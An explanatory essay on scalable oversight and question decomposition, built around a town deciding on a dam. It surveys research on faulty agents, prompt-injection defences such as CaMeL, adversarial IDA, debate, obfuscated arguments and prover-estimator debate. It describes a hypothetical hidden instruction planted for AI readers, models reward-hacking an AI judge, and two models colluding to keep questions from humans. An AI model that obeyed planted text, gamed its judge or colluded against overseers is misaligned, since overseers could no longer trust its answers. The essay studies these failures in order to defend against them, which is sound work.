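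A tree would prevent that kind of exchange, but it still depends on the answers it receives. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, compared the damage that faulty members do in groups with different structures. The researchers either rewrote a member's instructions so that it would make mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. Accuracy fell by about 24 points in groups where each member passed its work to the next, by about 11 points in groups where members dealt with one another as equals, and by less than 6 points in groups where one member ranked above the others.

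A newer experiment seems to contradict this apparent evidence for hierarchy. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports that when a fault damaged a message, flat groups still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

The two results agree, since a second copy of the information helped in both cases. In the groups that Huang and colleagues tested, the member at the top saw several versions of an answer from members who had all done the same piece of work, so it could notice when one was wrong. In the newer experiment, the evidence could travel by only one path in the hierarchy but by two in the flat group. When the fault occurred before the two paths separated, both depended on the same damaged material.

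The dam tree has no second path to the number of floods, so if Ba reported "Nineteen" instead of "Nine", B would have no other figure to compare it with.

The newer experiment also recorded whether any part of the system detected a failure. Among the runs where this could be compared, flat groups failed 32.1% of the time and hierarchies 94.7%. In flat groups, 51.6% of the failures went undetected, compared with 18.1% in hierarchies, so both structures had about 17 undetected failures per hundred runs. The second path removed many failures that the system would have detected anyway, but hardly any of the undetected ones. Undetected failures matter most to the town, because someone who wants to mislead it would try to cause them.

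Both experiments concern wrong information. Neither compared how well the structures withstand a member who argues cleverly, or a coordinator who divides the work to reach a chosen result. A persuader will choose mistakes that look normal, whereas mistakes planted at random will often look odd to the next reader, so the figures may make every structure seem safer than it would be against an opponent.

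### Keeping hidden instructions out

Engineers who build AI assistants already face this kind of opponent. An assistant reading someone's email may find a message containing the words "forward all invoices to this address", and may obey it as though its user had asked. This is called prompt injection. The building firm could do the same to the dam tree by adding a line of tiny print to its report telling any AI reader to recommend the dam.

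Training a model to ignore such instructions works only some of the time. Another approach is to accept that a model may follow them, and to limit what it can do after reading the text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes several ways to do this. In one, a separate model reads each document and can return only an answer such as "yes" or "no". A malicious document can falsify the answer about itself, but it can't affect how the other models read the other documents.

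*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further with a system called CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot take actions, reads the untrusted text and fills in the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse, for example, to send a private file to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

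The first model never reads the values and only refers to them by name, much as a node in meta-execution uses pointers. This makes CaMeL the working system most similar to Christiano's scheme, though its designers wanted to stop computer attacks, not guard against moral arguments.

On a standard set of email, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in place, while the same kind of assistant without the defence completed 84%. The difference is modest, but these tasks can mostly be programmed in advance. A request like "do whatever the letter from the council asks" is harder to carry out, because nobody can write the program before reading the letter.

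With a defence like this in the dam tree, Bc would read the firm's report but could return only a fraction between 0 and 1. Bc could not mention the old bridge, so the slow conversion through follow-up questions would fail at its first step.

Bc could still return the wrong fraction. If the tiny print persuaded it to report nine tenths instead of two thirds, the estimate of prevented damage would rise from 120,000 to 162,000 a year, and the dam would pay for itself in about 88 years instead of 150. CaMeL doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee covers what the assistant does and where its data goes, not whether a reader reports a document accurately within the permitted format. This gap is often tolerable in an email assistant, but a tree's only product is an answer, so a false value in the right format may be all that an attacker needs.

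The parallel applies even less to the decomposer. These defences are designed for cases where the danger is in the documents and the user and the model that plans the work are on the same side. They protect only the plan from interference. If the quarry owner writes that plan, he can ask about flood damage, the price of stone and the number of jobs, and the software will carry it out exactly. A reader who finds a page about cheaper river banks has nowhere to report it, because the plan calls only for a fraction.

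## Can the division of a question be checked?

A town that distrusts whoever divides the dam question can have several people divide it separately and compare their lists. Suppose each of three people has a 30% chance of forgetting to ask about higher river banks. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all three forget is 0.3³, or about 3%. Comparing lists also shows the town where wording changes the answer. If one list asks how many floods there were in the last hundred years and another asks about the last fifty, the answers are nine and six.

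Copies of Hugh would tend to forget the same things. If half of the 30% comes from a blind spot that every copy shares, all the lists will omit the banks at least 15% of the time, however many copies write one. AI systems may have the same problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make their outputs more correlated than people's. Different people would write more varied lists, but some may be partisans.

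Using three lists of questions at the top triples the size of the tree, and using three at each of ten levels makes the lowest level 59,049 times as large. Someone also has to read the lists together, and three lists as long as the dam tree's come to 54 words, well over the 38 that Christiano already thought fairly unsafe. Whoever merges the lists also gains power over how the question is framed. A rule that every question on any list must be sent out would prevent this, but a partisan could then list twenty separate harms.

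### Cheaper checks inside the tree

A node could have the right to refuse a question or suggest a better one. Node A could refuse to answer "Is the dam going to cost more than 20 million?" until someone removes the figure. A bare refusal adds almost no risk, because it is only one more entry in a list of 10⁸ permitted messages. A suggested rewording is riskier, because it lets a corrupted node steer its parent. Bc could propose a question about the old bridge, and the slow conversion through follow-up questions would start again. The town could allow only refusals and have a different node do the rewording.

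Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a similar role in their debates about physics. A "question-definer" explained what the original problem meant but saw only the debaters' questions about its wording, so neither side could persuade the definer with an argument.

Node Ba would not refuse "How many floods has the town had in the last hundred years?", because nothing looks wrong with it. If Ba could also read the parent question, it might add that six of the nine floods came in the last fifty years. But showing nodes the parent question gives up much of the isolation. Christiano's guarantee that subquestions become simpler no longer holds once a node has read the parent, and any opinion in the parent question would also reach the node. Ba still could not tell whether another node was investigating the river banks. Showing the parent to only one node in ten would preserve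 more isolation, but a single unfair question would go unchecked nine times out of ten.

The town could also give one node the main question and the list of subquestions, and ask what is missing. For the dam, this node would read 24 words, which is in the range where Christiano did not know what to expect. The experiments with garage mechanics suggest that the node should write its own list before it sees the existing one, since people who see an incomplete list tend to accept it. The node's answer must also bind the decomposer, who could otherwise ignore it.

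Assigning positions by lottery makes it less likely that a partisan wrote the division, though it doesn't check the division itself. It uses no bandwidth and leaves every node isolated. If 10% of people are partisans and three separately drawn top nodes decide by majority, partisans have control 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single top node. A lottery also ignores expertise, so it may put the surveyor at the bottom of the tree, and it has no effect in a single-person tree.

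### An opponent who looks for the weak point

An opponent has a reason to search for faults that a neutral colleague lacks. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* adds one to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the usual name for Christiano's plan of building each tree from models trained to imitate the last one. The opponent, or adversary, is a second model that learns to predict how good an answer will be. In the simplest version, every question splits in two:

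1. A person either answers the question or writes two subquestions.
2. The adversary scores both, by predicting how well the first model would answer them.
3. The tree works through the subquestion that the adversary expects to go worse, with some randomness in the choice. The first model answers the other one directly.
4. The person reads both answers, and then either answers the original question or writes two more subquestions.

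The adversary's scores save human effort and help an inspector find mistakes. A tree that splits in two for ten levels has 2,047 nodes. With a perfect adversary, an inspector could start at the top, follow the worst-scored answer at each level, and reach the mistake in about ten steps. The nodes stay mostly isolated because the adversary produces only scores.

In the dam tree, the adversary might direct an inspector to the doubtful "two thirds" in node Bc. Because it scores only subquestions somebody has written, it would never direct anyone to the river banks, which no subquestion covers. Two other risks raised in the proposal are that one model might become much stronger than the other, and that the two might cooperate to keep a particular question from reaching a person.

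An opponent who can argue is more useful here. In the physics debates, an opponent who had to dispute a single claim could not answer a set of true but misleading claims, so Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The opponent can dispute that question instead. In the dam tree, this opponent could accept all three answers and still object that the list leaves out a cheaper way to keep the town dry.

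This check weakens the town's limits on both bandwidth and isolation, because someone has to listen to an argument about the whole division from a person who wants to win. Even the 250-character limit in those debates allows about forty words. The fluent speaker might well volunteer to argue, though she would face one opponent on a fixed topic instead of a hall of two hundred people.

Experiments with AI systems give some support for having an opponent. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single model trained to score well with an AI judge on mathematics kept raising its score while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Training two models to argue against each other could reduce this problem. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, extra rounds of debate helped when a model had learned to exploit the judge, but improving the critic as well as the proposer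 made no clear difference. Both papers used tasks whose answers a machine can check, so they provide little evidence about a question like whether to flood eleven farms.

### Can a person tell that a division is sound?

Most arguments for debate and for question trees assume factored cognition. In its weak form, this is the hypothesis that every correct answer has a tree of subquestions in which a person can verify each answer at the bottom, and can also verify that each higher answer is right if the answers below it are right. The second condition concerns the division itself. Someone who reads the answers about costs, damage and farms has to be able to tell whether "no" follows from them.

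In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, looked for a case for debate that doesn't need this hypothesis. He assumed instead, roughly, that every misleading argument has a counterargument that defeats it and that a good debater can find it. A commenter replied that this assumption already implies the weak hypothesis. If every division also includes the question "What is the best objection to this?", a person who has the right answer to it can verify everything else.

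Demski objected that nobody can verify the answer to the added question. To know that an objection is the best one, a person would have to know how a perfect debater would play, which is very hard to compute. The commenter agreed that people would have to take such answers on trust, but thought the trust would be justified if training produced perfect debaters. Demski accepted that a person with access to such debaters could get these answers from them, but he did not accept the whole argument.

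People can verify a fault in a division once somebody points it out, but they can't verify that there are none. In the dam example, if the opponent says "the list ignores the river banks", anyone can look at the list and confirm it. But the town can only trust that a capable opponent looked hard if the reply is "no objection". Objections aren't always reliable either. One participant thought it safest to assume that every claim, true or false, has some convincing counterargument among all possible texts.

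### A flaw that neither side can find

Even a capable opponent can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the building firm has to defend the claim that the dam would stop a flood like the last one. Its opponent knows this is false because a reliable scale model failed, but nobody knows why it failed. The firm picks a statement that is about as likely to be true as false, such as that most of the water came down the main valley. It then makes two claims:

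1. Most of the water came down the main valley.
2. If it did, the dam would stop such a flood.

Together, these imply the firm's conclusion. Since the conclusion is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. The second is false if most of the water came down the main valley, and the first is false if it didn't. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.) Neither side knows which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano show that the firm can split both claims again in a similar way, giving four claims and then eight, with exactly one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

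If the judge checks ten of them at random, the chance of finding the false one is 10/1,024, or about 1%. An even chance would take 512 checks. Finding nothing is almost no reassurance either. A judge who began by thinking the argument equally likely to be honest or obfuscated would, after ten clean checks, put the chance that it is honest at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 50.2%.

Random checks work much better when an argument's conclusion would hold despite some mistakes. If it would hold even with 99 false steps, a wrong conclusion means that at least 100 steps are false. Ten random checks would then find at least one of them about 64% of the time, and thirty checks about 96%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for flaws, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed that many important decisions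 have no such argument.

The honest side can't avoid this problem by keeping its arguments short. In the physics debates, two honest arguments each had around thirty steps, even with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of the lowest steps to favour the honest side. A dishonest opponent can always say there must be a mistake somewhere. An expert may sense that an argument takes the wrong approach to a problem, but this is hard to explain to a judge if the feeling comes from having solved hundreds of similar problems.

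A question tree has the same weakness if a division includes questions that the nodes can't answer. Sometimes a person would have to unpack the whole tree to tell whether it used such a division and got the wrong answer, or used a good division and got the right one.

One solution is to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a person then needs to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is, because the competing debaters check the rest. But this requires a complete argument in words, and nobody could supply one for Hugh's reading of the farmer's letter.

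### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. One player, Alice, is the prover and divides the question. The other, Bob, is the estimator. He never has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability for "yes". A random draw with that probability gives Alice a small reward if it matches her answer.
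2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She divides the current claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles which subclaims count as true, and this implies a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
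5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob was from that judgment.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into four subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 1 in 4 chance of being false. If she divides one of these into four in the same way, he gives each new subclaim a 1 in 16 chance of being false. After five rounds, the person judges one of 1,024 claims, and Bob has given it a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. If Alice always says he is too doubtful, she usually gains a tiny amount, but once in 1,024 debates the claim is false and she loses nearly a full point, so her average gain is zero. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have had to pick the false claim himself and would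 nearly always have lost.

But Bob can also use the same doubts against an honest Alice. Suppose her true conclusion depends on twelve steps that must all hold. Bob can insist that exactly one is false and give each step a 1 in 12 chance of being false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only about 8 percentage points off on any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's division to be stable, which means that if each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the parent's answer changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is preferably small.

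For the argument with twelve necessary steps, ρ is 12. Suppose Alice instead relies on twelve surveys, eight of which support her, and needs a majority. Bob has to overturn two of the eight to reach a tie, so he must be wrong by 25 points on average about each of the eight, and ρ is 4. With five rounds, training needs on the order of ρ⁵ debates to give a useful signal, or about 1,000 for the surveys and 250,000 for the twelve necessary steps.

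Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of division. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable division, she can guarantee herself an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob who needs only moderately more computing power can hold her average score to

(her chance of being right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + a small error.

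The second result holds even if Alice's division of the question is unstable or obfuscated, so training for a high score should push her towards correct answers. But both results concern averages, and the second averages over many questions. A town that asks about only one dam therefore has an adviser with good incentives, but no proof that her answer is correct.

The guaranteed bound on Bob's size can also be very large. It grows with q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is about 16,000 for four subclaims and about 800 billion for twelve. A real Bob might be far smaller than this upper limit, but dividing a case into many pieces of evidence, which helps with stability, makes the guarantee much weaker.

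An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about the original problem. She had always cared most about telling an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. A judge can already avoid being deceived by rejecting both kinds, and the new protocol still rejects the honest ones unless they have a stable form. She also thought the protocol did not solve the physics examples. Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of the same model, but not if Alice is the firm's chief engineer and Bob is a resident relying on library books.

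The protocol's first test with trained models went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to debate questions about passages several thousand words long. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, the prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its subclaims often drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and what training can teach. That may be right, but the models had between one and eight billion parameters, and in the main setup the prover received at most about twenty updates. The experiment did not include obfuscated arguments, so it is still unknown whether the protocol handles them in practice.

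### Errors that every judge shares

Every method so far ends with somebody's judgment. Comparing copies of Hugh would never reveal his mistake about the overdue flood, and a prover who knew about this mistake could divide the dam question so that the whole case depended on it.

Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then overrule the human judge on up to that share of questions and substitute any answers he likes. If both players are perfect, Alice wins only if her argument holds up under every set of errors of that size. For example, Bob could overrule Hugh about the overdue flood, and Alice would then need another kind of evidence.

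Bob's power depends heavily on which questions the share ε refers to. Suppose ε is 1% of the questions people ordinarily meet, and one ordinary question in a thousand is about dams. Bob can then overrule every judgment about dams, and Alice can never win, even when she is right. A reader raised this kind of objection, using the example of whether computer programs ever stop running. If ε is instead 1% of the questions that come up in the debate, Bob has much less power. But debaters may steer towards strange questions, and people who are right about 99% of ordinary questions may be wrong about most of the strange ones.

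Readers also asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested paying for slower, more expert judgments on a sample of questions, which gives at least some information. Otherwise he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this sets ε by what is competitive, not by what is safe.

### Which checks would find the river banks?

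The checks differ more in what they catch than in how strict they are.

| Check | Most likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate lists | Omissions, wording or order that differ between people | Blind spots that everyone shares |
| Right to refuse or reword | Loaded or unclear wording | Omissions, order and the rule for combining answers |
| Showing the parent question | Subquestions that don't fit their purpose | Omissions |
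| Asking what is missing | Omissions that a fresh mind would notice | Wording, order and the rule for combining answers |
| Lottery for positions | Deliberate manipulation of any kind, by making it rarer | Honest mistakes |
| Adversary that scores subquestions | Bad answers to questions already asked | Faults in the division itself |
| Opponent who may dispute the division | Any fault the opponent can find and explain | Obfuscated arguments and errors the judge shares |
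| Prover-estimator debate | Arguments that hide a false step | Omissions, unless completeness is one of the claims |

Three of these can catch an omission directly: separate lists, a node for listing what is missing, and an opponent who may dispute the division. All three depend on somebody thinking of the river banks. In a single-person tree, only Hugh can do this, so the town should bring in someone else at least to look for omissions.

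In prover-estimator debate, Bob can act on a suspicion that something is missing from the division without naming it. The rules could require anyone who recommends for or against the dam to claim that no other protection would serve the town better. Bob could give this claim a probability of 50% without having heard of the river banks, and Alice would have to defend it. But even an honest Alice would struggle to do so, because nobody can list every alternative to a dam. Bob therefore needs some reason to suspect this particular list, because if he is always this doubtful, the town will reject good divisions along with bad ones.
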